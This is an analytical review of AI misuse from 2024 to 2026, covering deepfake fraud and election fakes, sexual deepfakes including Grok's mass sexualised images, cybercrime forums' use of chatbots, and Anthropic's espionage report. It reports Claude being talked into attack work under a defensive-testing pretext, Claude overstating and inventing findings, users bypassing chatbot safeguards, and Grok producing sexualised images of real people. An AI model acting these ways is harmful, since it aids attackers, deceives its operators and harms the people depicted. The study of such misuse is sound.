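In *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots*, Stockwell (2025) identified three uses of AI in the 2025 elections: financial scams that exploited the campaigns, attempts to reduce turnout, and more sophisticated disinformation. In the last week of Ireland's presidential race, for example, a fake news bulletin showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing. She won with about 63% of the vote. Some political parties also made fakes. In the Netherlands, Geert Wilders apologised after it emerged that two of his members of parliament were behind a Facebook page that published AI images of a rival. In Hungary, an adviser to Prime Minister Viktor Orbán posted an AI video in which the opposition leader Péter Magyar appeared to promise pension cuts. Magyar's party won the April 2026 election by a wide margin.

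Deepfakes didn't decide the races that were won by wide margins, but they could still decide a close one. In *Cyber threats to Canada's democratic process* (2025), the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security expects foreign actors' fakes to reach more people as their methods improve, but says it is hard to predict which ones will. Poland Insight's *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises* describes a Turing Institute review of the period up to December 2025, which found that AI had mostly confused voters rather than changed outcomes.

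### Fraud

The best-known deepfake fraud took place in Hong Kong in January 2024. An employee in the finance department of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message, supposedly from the company's chief financial officer in Britain, asking for secret payments. The employee suspected a scam until joining a video call with what seemed to be the officer and several colleagues, all of whom were fake. The employee then made 15 transfers totalling HK$200m (about $25m) to five bank accounts. A police officer on the case thought that the fraudsters had downloaded genuine videos in advance and added AI voices, which would mean the fakes played a script and did not converse.

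The UCL delegates thought criminals would find it easier to impersonate someone to an individual than to an institution, so they rated this crime lower on profit than on the other three scales. They did not foresee that criminals could target company employees who can transfer far more money than they own.

It is often unclear whether a criminal used a deepfake. Victims usually have no recording, and an ordinary impression over a bad telephone line can fool a worried listener. Some of the cases below are much better confirmed than others.

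| Case | Loss | Basis for calling it a deepfake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| British energy company, 2019 | €220,000 | the company's insurer, from the victim's account of the voice |
| Transfers after a call from a "company director", 2020 | $35m | investigators in the United Arab Emirates, in a court filing |
| Arup, 2024 | $25m | a police investigation, and the company's confirmation |
| Romance fraud gang in Hong Kong, 2024 | $46m | police arrested 27 people and seized equipment |
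| Finance director in Singapore, 2025 | $499,000, which police recovered | a police investigation |

Europol's 2022 report presents the $35m case as fact. The investigators may well have been right, but they published no analysis of the voice. The $46m figure for the Hong Kong gang is the total it took from its victims, some of whom would probably have paid without seeing a fake face.

The evidence is weakest for voice-cloning scam calls to families. In 2023 Jennifer DeStefano told the US Senate about a caller who claimed to have kidnapped her daughter and played what sounded exactly like the girl crying. The call was widely reported as voice cloning, but nobody has shown that the caller used AI. That year the antivirus company McAfee surveyed about 7,000 adults in seven countries, and a quarter said that they or someone they knew had experienced an AI voice scam. Respondents could only guess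 whether the voice was artificial, and McAfee has a commercial interest because it sells protection against scams.

Official counts of confirmed deepfake fraud are very small. In June 2024 Hong Kong's government told legislators that police had received three reports of fraud involving deepfakes since the start of 2023. The city recorded almost 40,000 frauds of all kinds in 2023. Nobody has a good measure of losses from deepfakes alone. The FBI's figure of $893m in reported losses for 2025 covers every kind of AI and relies on victims' belief that AI was involved.

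The marginal risk from AI is smaller still, since criminals could already do much of this without it. The technology company Ubiquiti lost $46.7m in 2015 to fraudsters who used only email. From 2015 a gang in France and Israel impersonated the French defence minister, Jean-Yves Le Drian, on video calls with a silicone mask and a copy of his office, and took about €55m from wealthy victims. AI makes such fraud cheaper. A gang needs no talented actor and can use a different face for each victim, so a fraud that once took weeks of preparation may be profitable even against people with modest savings. Corder (2025), in *Europol warns AI is making organized crime 'more precise and devastating'*, reports a strongly worded warning along these lines. The direction is plausible, but Europol's experts had also said in 2022 that criminals tend to adopt new technology early, whereas the evidence from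 ransomware is that they mostly keep using what already works, and deepfake fraud has grown more slowly than its publicity.

### Sexual abuse

In September 2019 the Dutch company Deeptrace, later renamed Sensity, found 14,678 deepfake videos online. Of these, 96% were non-consensual pornography, and all the people in the pornographic videos were women. The four largest websites for such videos had attracted about 134 million views. By December 2020 the company had found 85,047 deepfake videos, and the number was doubling every six months.

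Deeptrace's 2019 estimate that 96% of deepfakes were pornographic may be somewhat too high. The company sold detection software, and pornographic deepfakes were easier to find than political ones because whole websites specialised in them. But even if its search missed nine out of ten of the other deepfakes, pornography would still have made up about 70% of the total, so the main use of the technology was already clear in 2019. The figure doesn't describe today's share, because people have since used AI to make enormous numbers of ordinary videos.

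The criminologists Asher Flynn, Anastasia Powell and colleagues have since surveyed 6,109 people in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, and 14.1% said that someone had made, shared or threatened to share a digitally altered sexual image of them. Rebecca Umbach, Nicola Henry and colleagues later surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries about AI-made sexual images, and 2.2% reported being victims while 1.8% admitted making, sharing or threatening to share them. The first survey's victim rate is probably higher mostly because it asked about any kind of digital editing. A few false answers could distort a figure as low as 2.2%, but surveys also miss the many victims who never learn that an image exists.

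Rates seem to be higher among young people. The child protection charity Thorn surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 in 2024, and about 6% said that someone had made a deepfake nude of them. In South Korea, police recorded 156 sexual deepfake cases in 2021 and more than 900 in the first ten months of 2024. About four-fifths of the suspects they caught in 2024 were teenagers. The offenders in these cases were often classmates of the victims, whereas warnings about deepfakes had concentrated on hostile states and organised criminals.

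The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, recorded 13 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. It classed 65% of the 2025 videos in the most severe legal category. The counts depend on where its analysts look, and the steep rise partly reflects the arrival of good video generators. The analysts see only a fraction of the material, so the true number is certainly higher.

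#### The Grok images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began replying to photographs of women by asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to put the women in bikinis or transparent clothing. Grok did so and posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok produced in 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million of the total were sexualised, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children.

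Each image in the sample stands for about 230, so the estimate for children comes from roughly 100 images. That is enough to establish the scale but not the exact number. The group's broad definition of "sexualised" covered images of people in underwear or swimwear as well as more explicit ones, including some of people who don't exist. The New York Times used a different method and estimated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had made. The IWF said its analysts had found sexual images of girls aged 11 to 13 on a dark web forum, whose users claimed to have made them with Grok.

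Governments responded within days:

- Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok.
- Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation of X on 12 January 2026, and the European Commission opened one two weeks later.
- California's attorney general began an inquiry and ordered xAI to stop producing such images.
- French prosecutors, who were already investigating X, searched its Paris offices in February.

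X first limited the public image tool to paying subscribers, which the British government called insulting to victims. In mid-January X said it would stop Grok from editing real people into revealing clothes, but Reuters reporters still obtained such images in tests weeks later. "Nudify" apps had offered the same capability for years, but X made it available to hundreds of millions of people on a mainstream network, where they could use it by posting a reply, without looking for a specialist site or hiding what they were doing.

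### Why the most visible harm got the least attention

Public warnings about deepfakes were right about the technology but wrong to present voters as the main victims. Most of the documented harm has fallen on women and girls. Samantha Cole, a journalist at Vice's Motherboard, had already reported on the first pornographic deepfakes in December 2017, before almost anyone was writing about deepfakes in elections.

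Part of the explanation is how experts measure seriousness. The UCL organisers noted that delegates generally rated severe harm to one person below harm to large numbers of people or to society. The delegates put AI-assisted stalking, a category that included domestic abuse, near the bottom. They agreed that such crimes could be extremely damaging, but thought they couldn't meaningfully be carried out at scale. Under the formula, a low harm score was enough to give a crime a low ranking even if it was easy to commit and hard to stop. The assumption about scale was wrong for sexual images, because software can produce millions of them, each harming a particular person.

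The experts' own jobs also affected which harms got attention. Europol's report grew out of sessions with law enforcement specialists, who were especially concerned about public discourse and social cohesion. It listed non-consensual pornography among the criminal uses of deepfakes but gave it less space than disinformation or forged documents. Elections also suit journalists and funders because they have fixed dates and powerful potential victims, while a girl whose classmates share a fake picture of her often wants nobody to hear about it.

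The sceptics adopted the same priorities. Kapoor and Narayanan named non-consensual images and child abuse material as real dangers but set them aside, which was reasonable in an essay on political misinformation. Simon, Altay and Mercier wrote only about misinformation. So both sides spent years arguing over whether deepfakes would decide elections, and because the sceptics argued their case successfully, it was easy to conclude that the threat from deepfakes in general was overblown.

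Election deepfakes and sexual deepfakes overlap. During the British campaign of 2024, Channel 4 News found a website with more than 400 altered sexual pictures of over 30 well-known politicians, almost all women. The Turing Institute counted 16 viral cases of AI deception in the same campaign. Stockwell warned that such abuse could discourage women from standing for office, an effect on democracy that studies of vote shares would not detect.

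Gaps in the law made the harm harder to count. In England and Wales, sharing a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent became a specific offence in January 2024, but making one became an offence only in February 2026, a few weeks after the Grok images appeared. Until then, police often had no crime to record when a woman reported that someone had made a deepfake of her.

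## Generative AI on cybercrime forums, 2022 to mid-2026

After ChatGPT's release, security companies and journalists warned that hacking would become nearly as easy as typing a sentence, so that a teenager who can't program could write malicious software (malware). People who sold chatbots to criminals made similar promises. One advertisement from early 2023 offered illegal services to anyone "without ever leaving the comfort of their home".

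*What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) cites a 2025 report from MIT's Sloan School of Management that claimed 80% of ransomware used AI. Experienced security professionals quickly debunked the claim.

These warnings assume that beginners would do serious harm if they had the technical skill. Collier and Clayton (2022) questioned that assumption in *A “sophisticated attack”?*, a few months before ChatGPT came out. They observed that almost every cybercrime gets reported as a "sophisticated attack", however ordinary it is, and that this has misled criminologists and policymakers. Hacked companies have a reason to use the phrase, since a skilled attacker makes them look less careless. Beginners can also already get finished tools for little or nothing, so a chatbot that writes malware helps them only if it improves on those tools.

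### How a new crime grows

Ross Anderson and Richard Clayton, who had worked on the cost studies, later joined two colleagues to ask why some cybercrimes spread and others fizzle out. Their paper *Silicon den* (2021) compares cybercriminals to technology entrepreneurs and sets out the six-stage model that Hughes and colleagues later applied to AI.

The preconditions for ransomware, for example, were companies that could not work without their files and a currency whose payments banks could not reverse. Barriers to entry can be money, equipment or contacts as well as skill. A pathway to scale lets an offender go from ten victims to ten thousand, unless a bottleneck prevents this. A shortage of money mules, for instance, limited thefts from bank accounts. Defenders may be weak or focused on other threats. At saturation, competing offenders cannot earn much more.

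Anderson and colleagues hoped the model would help predict which new crimes will grow. The model has no numbers, so a forecaster can use it to look for what is holding a crime back but not to calculate how fast the crime will spread.

A post about the model on Light Blue Touchpaper says that criminals, unlike legitimate founders, can't raise venture capital or sell shares. They must pay for experiments out of their profits, like a start-up with "the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". A reader replied that governments invest in some gangs and use them as agents. Hughes and colleagues argue that the rest have little money or expertise for research. New kinds of attack nearly always come from universities, security companies and governments, while the underground mostly invents new ways to run a business.

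### Spam websites, stage by stage

Hughes and colleagues found the clearest use of chatbots in mass-produced websites. The owner fills a site with articles, tries to raise its Google ranking and earns money when visitors see the advertisements. Some of this is fraud and some is only a nuisance, but the business passes through all six stages.

1. The preconditions existed long before chatbots. Google sends visitors to the pages it ranks highly, advertisers pay for those visitors, and forum members share ready-made site templates.
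2. The main barrier to entry was the cost of text, and chatbots lowered it. One forum member explained that a public list of local doctors could become hundreds of pages once a chatbot had turned each entry into sentences.
3. A single site earns very little, so the pathway to scale is to run a lot of them.
4. The bottleneck is human labour. Owners still edit the articles, repair the messy code of AI-built pages, which search engines can struggle to read, and manage dozens of sites at once.
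5. The defender, Google, is not weak. After it changed its ranking system in March 2024, forum members were asking how anyone with an entirely AI-written blog was still growing.
6. Saturation came quickly because everybody had the same chatbots. Google also began to show AI summaries above its search results, and some people stopped searching and asked a chatbot. From 2024 onwards, forum members complained of falling income.

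Cheaper text need not make spammers richer, as an invented example shows. Suppose an article costs $10 to commission and earns $12 from advertising, for a profit of $2. A chatbot cuts the cost to $1, which raises the profit to $11. Other spammers do the same, and soon there are ten times as many articles for the same number of readers, so each earns $1.20, for a profit of 20 cents. A spammer who now publishes ten times as many articles is back to a profit of $2, and one who still pays $10 for an article loses $8.80 on it. Readers have ten times as much junk to get through.

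Hughes and colleagues suggest that spammers might return to making fewer, better pages, or that search might get so bad that more people abandon it for chatbots. Some forum members are already preparing for the second outcome by trying to get chatbots to mention their products. One claimed to own more than 30% of the sources that a chatbot used for a niche subject, but said this had not yet brought in any visitors.

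### Reading the forums

To find out how offenders were using AI, Hughes and colleagues searched the CrimeBB collection of forum posts for words such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model". The search returned 808,526 threads, most of them from before ChatGPT. Dropping those left 97,895 threads that began between 1 November 2022 and 10 December 2025. Words like "model" turn up in many conversations that have nothing to do with AI, so not all of the 97,895 threads they searched were about AI.

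They read 3,203 of these threads by hand. They picked 300 at random, spread across forums and dates, and another 300 at random from the 122 topics that a program had sorted the threads into. A language model running on their own computers chose the other 2,603. Two researchers then noted the themes that came up in the sample. One of them also read more than 20,000 further discussions and spent about five hours browsing copies of the forums.

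Hughes and colleagues also had the model label each thread it chose, and two of the labels were directly relevant to the warning about novices. The model marked 106 threads as cases in which AI had helped someone overcome a barrier, and 244 as cases in which AI had changed how someone worked. When the researchers read the threads, they found that about 80% of the model's choices concerned AI and coding, but that it had mislabeled almost all of them. They had missed the problem when they checked its work on 100 threads beforehand, because fewer than five of those had received either label.

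The researchers discarded the labels and, to their credit, said so, but the study therefore has no count of beginners who got past a barrier with AI's help. Its main conclusions depend on their own reading. The topic program also failed to assign a topic to 43.7% of threads on six forum boards devoted to AI, so its monthly counts of AI discussions are certainly too low.

### WormGPT and other criminal chatbots

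Most of the early publicity went to chatbots that sellers had designed, or said they had designed, for criminals, the best known being WormGPT. *Malla* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2024) studied this trade in 2023, when it was new. Sellers took a public model such as OpenAI's, or a downloadable model without safeguards, put a website or chat window in front of it and charged for access. The study covered 212 of these services, which ran on eight underlying systems. The researchers gained access and had the services write malicious code, phishing emails and fake websites. The services could produce basic attack code, so the capability was real but limited.

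The forum threads show little sign that criminals gained much from generative AI. Hughes and colleagues found fewer than 25 threads discussing WormGPT at any one time. People asked for free access or speculated about the future of hacking, and those who had tried such tools often complained that the code was useless without an expert to fix it. The researchers found no significant evidence that beginners used them to learn hacking or to build working tools. In 2024, people who said they had developed one much-publicised product wrote that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and that anyone could get the same results without it. They blamed the media for its reputation.

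Hughes and colleagues think much of the interest was social. Beginners enjoyed getting a chatbot to talk about forbidden subjects and showing one another the results, much as earlier newcomers had enjoyed visiting fake torture sites on the dark web. Talk of criminal chatbots has declined since early 2024, as members have turned to ordinary ones.

### Who gained from ordinary chatbots

Forum members who praised chatbots mostly praised them for routine programming. One had tried ten scripts for sorting email, none of which worked, before ChatGPT wrote a working one on its first attempt. Many of these stories were about day jobs or hobbies rather than crime. Members who knew how to program said the tools saved them time, but warned that a beginner would not know which part of the code had broken or what to ask for next. When one user posted instructions for disguising malware with a chatbot's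 help, another replied that security analysts should celebrate if this was the next generation of attackers.

Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a chatbot to discover a new security flaw or make a meaningfully better attack tool.

Claims that AI helps only the skilled call for caution because they often came from skilled forum members, whose standing depends on being hard to replace. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that members were trying to protect the value of skill, and that people are bad at judging their own productivity. A malware writer quoted by Dupont and colleagues argued that AI could not do the job, then added, "I am probably trying to protect my job out here".

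The gains were clearer in frauds that depend on volume. Members used chatbots to write ebooks for sale, run social media accounts and promote worthless cryptocurrencies. Many of these schemes made a few hundred dollars a week at best. In another long-standing scheme, offenders pose as women in sexual chats, using stock pictures and videos. Some now used chatbots to handle many conversations at once, while others used AI to make a few conversations more convincing. One claimed to reply with a cloned voice and, in rare cases, to appear on video with a false face.

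Saturation affected this business too. Members complained that customers had become suspicious of automated replies and that lonely people were turning to companion chatbots instead. Some concluded that a real woman who answered her own messages could now charge more. Discussing AI-generated "influencers", one member offered to bet that 4,995 out of 5,000 imitators would fail.

There was little sign of AI running the rest of a criminal business. Hughes and colleagues looked for people selling AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own) to manage servers, control botnets or move stolen money, but found almost no discussion of the idea up to the end of 2025.

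### What the safeguards achieved

Hughes and colleagues are critical of the AI industry, but they think the safeguards that companies build into chatbots have made large-scale misuse by beginners harder. Forum members got around the safeguards fairly easily in 2023 and much of 2024. After that, they complained that ways of doing so were scarce and usually stopped working within days. Many fell back on models they could download and run themselves, which were slower and generally much worse. On XSS, a forum for experienced hackers, a member told the users Dupont studied not to bother running their own models, since a home computer would never offer even 1% of what the commercial services did.

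Prices are another sign. In 2023 a forum member was selling fake nude pictures of real women for $1 each, or $75 for 90. If customers were willing to pay, they could not easily make the pictures themselves. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking such prices over time as a rough measure of how well safeguards work. The price fell to zero when Grok began making sexualised pictures for any X user who asked.

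The complaints fit the British AI Security Institute's finding that its experts took far longer to get round the biological safeguards on newer models. But they are limited evidence, because a person whose method works has good reason not to post it. Safeguards also can't stop requests that look innocent. A fraudster can ask for a tidy website or a fluent email, so many of the most useful applications on the forums did not require breaking any rules.

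Fear of surveillance may also have deterred some offenders. In Dupont's material, a member of XSS advised others to imagine, whenever they opened a chat, that "you have been summoned to the police station". Others suspected that criminal chatbots were traps, or that the sellers were stealing from their customers. Companies that monitor their users can therefore discourage misuse even when they fail to block a particular request.

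### The first half of 2026

Hughes and colleagues later extended the study to 10 July 2026, and their collection grew from 97,895 threads to 175,290. If both samples came from the same forums, matching threads were appearing about four times as fast as before.

The main change was that Claude, Anthropic's model, became a common tool for writing code on the forums, as it did in legitimate companies. Members mostly used it to write the ordinary software that an illegal business needs. Beginners still complained that they could not get anything useful out of it, and there were many more complaints about projects that had become impossible to maintain. Members advertised and requested packaged instructions for AI models, known as skills. Swindlers sold fake Claude subscriptions to other members. Where members did discuss agents, they mostly used them for dull administrative work and running fake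 accounts.

A new kind of post became common, in which someone announced a finished program built with AI and complained that nobody would pay for it. This suggests that one barrier to entry had fallen, at least for software that is easy to build. But writing the program was never the hard part of making money, and prices for programming work fell because so many people could now do it. Some members were supplementing their income from fraud with low-paid manual jobs.

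The sample for 2026 is weaker than the first. A language model chose 548 of the 575 threads the researchers read, and they had warned that threads chosen this way exaggerate how much of the forum's activity is AI-assisted coding. The rise of Claude is probably real anyway, because a simple search for its name, which did not depend on the model's choices, shows a rapid increase in mentions in early 2026. It is less certain that beginners were still failing, because people post when they get stuck, and someone whose program worked may have had nothing to ask.

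The researchers' advice to governments, police and companies is "don't panic". They conclude that up to mid-2026 there was no evidence that AI had caused major structural change in hacking, but they consider harassment an urgent problem, especially the mass harassment of women. Many forum members have day jobs in computing, and the researchers also worry that some may turn to crime if AI puts programmers out of work.

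*AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, the University of Edinburgh's press release about the study, advises "don't panic yet". It says the immediate danger comes from companies and individuals who install poorly secured AI systems, which could open them to "catastrophic new attacks" that need little effort or skill. The forum data offer hardly any support for this, since Hughes and colleagues saw no practical discussion of attacking other people's AI systems, apart from some talk of badly built websites. The prediction may be right, but it is another warning about what unskilled people will soon be able to do, and it needs the same checking as the one the study tested.

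### Two other studies of the underground

Dupont and colleagues worked with Flare Systems, a company that monitors criminal forums and employs one of the researchers. Their search for discussions of AI between January and July 2025 returned 12,707 threads, of which they kept 163 from 21 forums. Some of these forums were invitation-only and for experienced offenders, whereas CrimeBB covers forums that anyone can join. The researchers rated about 32% of the conversations as highly expert and about 40% as showing no technical knowledge beyond ordinary chatbot use.

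They reached much the same conclusion as the larger study, writing that offenders were still at the stage of "experimental curiosity" in the first half of 2025. Members discussed ordinary products more than criminal ones. Legal AI tools came up in 61 threads, of which 32 mentioned ChatGPT and 17 mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese model that members considered more permissive. The researchers counted 27 criminal products in another 50 threads, but 21 of these came up only once or twice. WormGPT came up most often, with 13 mentions, although one member warned that the original had disappeared and that the versions now on sale were scams. Flare sells information about criminal threats and would profit from alarming results, which makes these modest ones more believable.

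The expert forums did contain activity that Hughes and colleagues had not seen. One seller offered an automated caller that would talk to fraud victims in several languages. Other members discussed using chatbots to rehearse a deception before trying it on a real company, or to negotiate with ransomware victims. In March 2025 members of Exploit, a leading Russian-language forum, asked for an AI section and got one.

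Dupont said in Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* that an offer to sell something is weak evidence that anybody uses it. He still proposed tracking the share of criminal goods whose sellers claim to use AI. Sellers have no reason to hide the claim, so a steep rise would at least show where the trade was heading. He expected fraud to benefit sooner than malware, partly because companies have AI systems to defend them and most individuals do not.

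In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) later looked specifically at fraud. They collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments, dated February 2018 to January 2026, from nine communities on Dread, a dark web discussion site modelled on Reddit. They grouped the communities by the part of a fraud each deals with, and counted posts and comments that contained any of 32 AI-related terms.

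| Subject of the community | Posts and comments | Mentions of AI | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hacking tools | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
| Stolen card data | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Fraud techniques | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| Forged identity documents | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Attacks on banks | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Laundering the money | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |
| All | 373,024 | 1,102 | 0.30% |

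The researchers found 83 mentions of AI in the 58 months before ChatGPT's release and 1,019 afterwards. But 62% of all mentions came from the hacking community, and people who discussed robbing banks and laundering the proceeds hardly mentioned AI. Criminal chatbots such as WormGPT accounted for 109 mentions, compared with 375 for ChatGPT.

Sundriyal and colleagues write that AI "saturates" the communities where offenders build knowledge, but that word overstates its presence, since AI makes up 1% of the content. Their evidence for using the hacking community as an early warning for the others is also weak. AI was first mentioned 18 months after ChatGPT's release in the bank community and 27 months after it in the laundering community, but each delay is based on a single post or comment.

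The low totals also miss anyone who wrote only "AI", because the 32 terms include product names and technical phrases but not that word. More importantly, a fraudster who has a chatbot polish a letter to a bank has no need to mention it on the forum. The comparison between communities is more reliable than the totals because the same terms apply to all of them. If the bank and laundering communities had mentioned AI as often as the average community outside hacking, they would have had about 9 and 15 mentions, three times the actual numbers.

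These three studies agree that criminal chatbots mattered little and that ordinary ones mattered more, but they agree less about fraud than it first seems. Hughes and Dupont find the most promising uses in fraud, yet the Dread communities that commit fraud barely discuss AI. Fraudsters may use AI for writing and translation and see nothing in it worth discussing, or the main users may be organised gangs, which do not need advice from a public forum. Dupont and colleagues mention early evidence from Chainalysis that AI tools make online scams larger and more profitable, but the gangs able to afford the tools may already have been the most successful.

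### What silence on a forum proves

All of this research relies on forum data, which mostly miss governments and closed gangs. Some contributors are police officers and security analysts, who join forums under false names and have to post regularly to be believed. Offenders may also keep their best methods to themselves.

Hughes and colleagues accept most of this, granting that some offenders may have found AI very useful for technical work without saying so, and that discussion may have moved to Telegram, Discord or YouTube. But they argue that on these forums, anything that works soon attracts people who sell it, teach it or offer help with it, and they found no such market for AI hacking. They also point out that members talked freely about AI where it did help, as in spam and fake accounts.

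Silence on the forums is stronger evidence that AI has not made many members better hackers if members were likely to discuss such a change. Suppose an observer starts with a 50% probability that the change has happened. If it had an 80% chance of showing up in the threads, finding no sign of it lowers that probability to about 17%. If the chance was only 30%, the probability falls only to about 41%.

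The chance is probably well below 80%. A spammer risks little by boasting, but someone with a new way into company networks could lose it by talking, and could go to prison. A market in AI hacking tools may also never appear if ordinary AI products are good enough. Hughes and colleagues noticed that when forum members asked for bots that could browse websites like a person, others told them to use the AI companies' own agents, and no underground market developed. A lack of sellers could therefore mean either that there is no demand for a tool or that people already have it.

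The researchers also explain two similar declines in discussion differently. Talk of using AI to write articles peaked early and then declined, and they suggest this was because the methods had started to work and members no longer needed advice. Talk of criminal chatbots also declined, which they take as a sign of failure. They may be right both times, since members described the chatbots as useless and kept running AI-written websites, but they could not have distinguished success from failure by the number of threads alone.

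Another weakness is their use of research on legitimate programmers. To support the view that AI coding tools disappoint, they cite a 2025 experiment by Joel Becker and colleagues, in which experienced developers expected AI to speed them up but took 19% longer with it. The experiment tested tools from early 2025, and later ones are far better. It also fits poorly with their own finding that experts gained the most, because it tested only experienced developers. Dupont and colleagues cite newer research that found measurable gains among professional programmers.

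Hughes and colleagues have a better argument, which does not depend on how good the tools are. They say programming never limited most cybercrime, because the scripts already existed and the hard parts were finding victims, avoiding detection and getting paid. In the first half of 2026, forum members adopted much better coding tools and most of their businesses did not improve, which supports them. But the argument covers only AI used as a programmer's assistant. An agent that could choose victims, break in and handle the money would remove several bottlenecks at once. The data also end on 10 July 2026, before that autumn's attacks.

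## Attacks by AI agents in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 Anthropic reported the first large espionage campaign in which an AI agent did most of the work. A year later, British officials said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly. Between these two reports, both alarmists and sceptics made claims that people can now check.

### The claim that AI drove 80% of ransomware

In *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a 2025 working paper from MIT's Sloan School of Management, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues wrote that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. Two of the four researchers worked for Safe Security, which sells software for managing cyber risk.

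The researchers had collected 2,811 attacks and attributed 2,272 of them, or 80.83%, to eight gangs that they classed as users of AI. This total includes every attack by those gangs, from LockBit's 815 to FunkSec's 74. An attack therefore counted as AI-driven if the researchers believed that the gang behind it used AI at all, even if nobody had found a trace of AI in the attack itself.

The classification was weak too. For most of the eight gangs, Siegel and colleagues cited a general account of the gang, such as a US government advisory. For Akira, they cited an article predicting that the gang would launch AI-driven attacks in 2025, the year after the study period. Their source for FunkSec did describe a gang that used AI, but FunkSec carried out fewer than 3% of the attacks. Siegel and colleagues also called WannaCry and NotPetya AI-powered, although both were ordinary self-spreading programs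 from 2017.

Several outlets repeated the figure before specialists looked at the method. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who monitors many ransomware gangs, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). He pointed out that Emotet, a program the paper described as AI-driven, had not existed for years. MIT Sloan then took the paper down. Siegel replied that its main points were that criminals were using AI more in ransomware attacks and that someone should find a way to measure this. The second point was sound, but nobody has yet found a good way to measure that use.

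### Anthropic's espionage report

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributed the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful.

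Human operators chose the targets, persuaded Claude that it was doing defensive testing, and approved each move to a more serious stage. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, from looking for a way in to sorting the stolen data. In one example Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. But Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, so the operators had to check everything. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

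Many outsiders did not believe Anthropic's account, partly because the company published no technical traces that other organisations could look for in their own systems. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes one consultant's verdict, "90% Flex 10% Value", and BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports that some critics called the story made up. An Anthropic official told CyberScoop that he could not share all the evidence pointing to China.

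The 80–90% figure is also hard to interpret because Anthropic does not state its unit. In Anthropic's two worked examples, people supplied only a few per cent of the working time, well below the 10–20% that Anthropic gives for the whole campaign. Neither measure clearly includes the time people spent building the system. The figure therefore shows little more than that the AI did most of the work.

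Dan Tentler, a security consultant, refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could, according to Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025). However, the reported capability was plausible, because researchers at New York University had already used a public version of ChatGPT that year to automate large parts of a ransomware attack, as CyberScoop noted.

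Ars Technica also questioned the value of the automation because so few attacks succeeded. By security economists' reasoning, this objection is weak because a low success rate matters only relative to the cost of each attempt. Suppose a team working by hand can attack five targets and gets into two, while an agent attacks 30 and gets into four. The agent has twice as many victims, even though its success rate is a third of the team's.

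The critics had a stronger case about novelty. Beaumont said that the attackers "aren't inventing something new here", and Ars Technica compared the agents to hacking toolkits that had existed for decades without making attacks much more severe. Anthropic agreed that the group had relied overwhelmingly on existing open-source tools, but expected other groups to copy the technique quickly because it needed nothing rare.

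### The NCSC's forecasts

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, had been making forecasts about AI since January 2024. They are easier to score than most official warnings because the NCSC uses terms with defined probability ranges. "Unlikely" means 25–35%, "likely" 55–75%, "highly likely" 80–90% and "almost certain" at least 95%.

The table draws on two NCSC reports, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* and *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. It also draws on a June 2026 lecture by the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, summarised in RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, and on the agency's November 2026 annual report, covered in The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026).

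| Published | Forecast | Probability | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2024 | AI increases the volume and impact of attacks | almost certain | January 2026 | serious incidents rose, cause unknown |
| January 2024 | attackers make more advanced use of AI before 2025 | unlikely | end of 2024 | no well-documented case, so probably right |
| January 2024 | only groups with expertise, resources and good training data make sophisticated use of AI | highly likely | 2025 | right about expertise, wrong about data |
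| May 2025 | AI tools increase attacks on known flaws that owners have not fixed | almost certain | 2027 | already happening |
| May 2025 | AI tools give more groups the ability to break in | highly likely | 2027 | already happening |
| May 2025 | fully automated advanced attacks, from start to finish | unlikely | 2027 | achieved in simulation |
| June 2026 | attackers use AI to exploit known flaws in old infrastructure technology at scale | likely | 2028 | not due |
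| November 2026 | ransomware attack on infrastructure involving AI-powered malware | highly likely | 2028 | not due |

The date set by the first forecast has passed, but the figures that might test it are ambiguous. ADS's *UK experiencing four 'nationally significant' cyber attacks every week* (2025) reports that the NCSC handled 204 nationally significant attacks in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before. The total number of incidents it handled hardly changed, at 429 compared with 430. The agency did not say how many involved AI, and criminals choosing bigger victims without using AI could have produced the same rise. The prediction about the severity of attacks was therefore right, but its claim about the cause remains untested.

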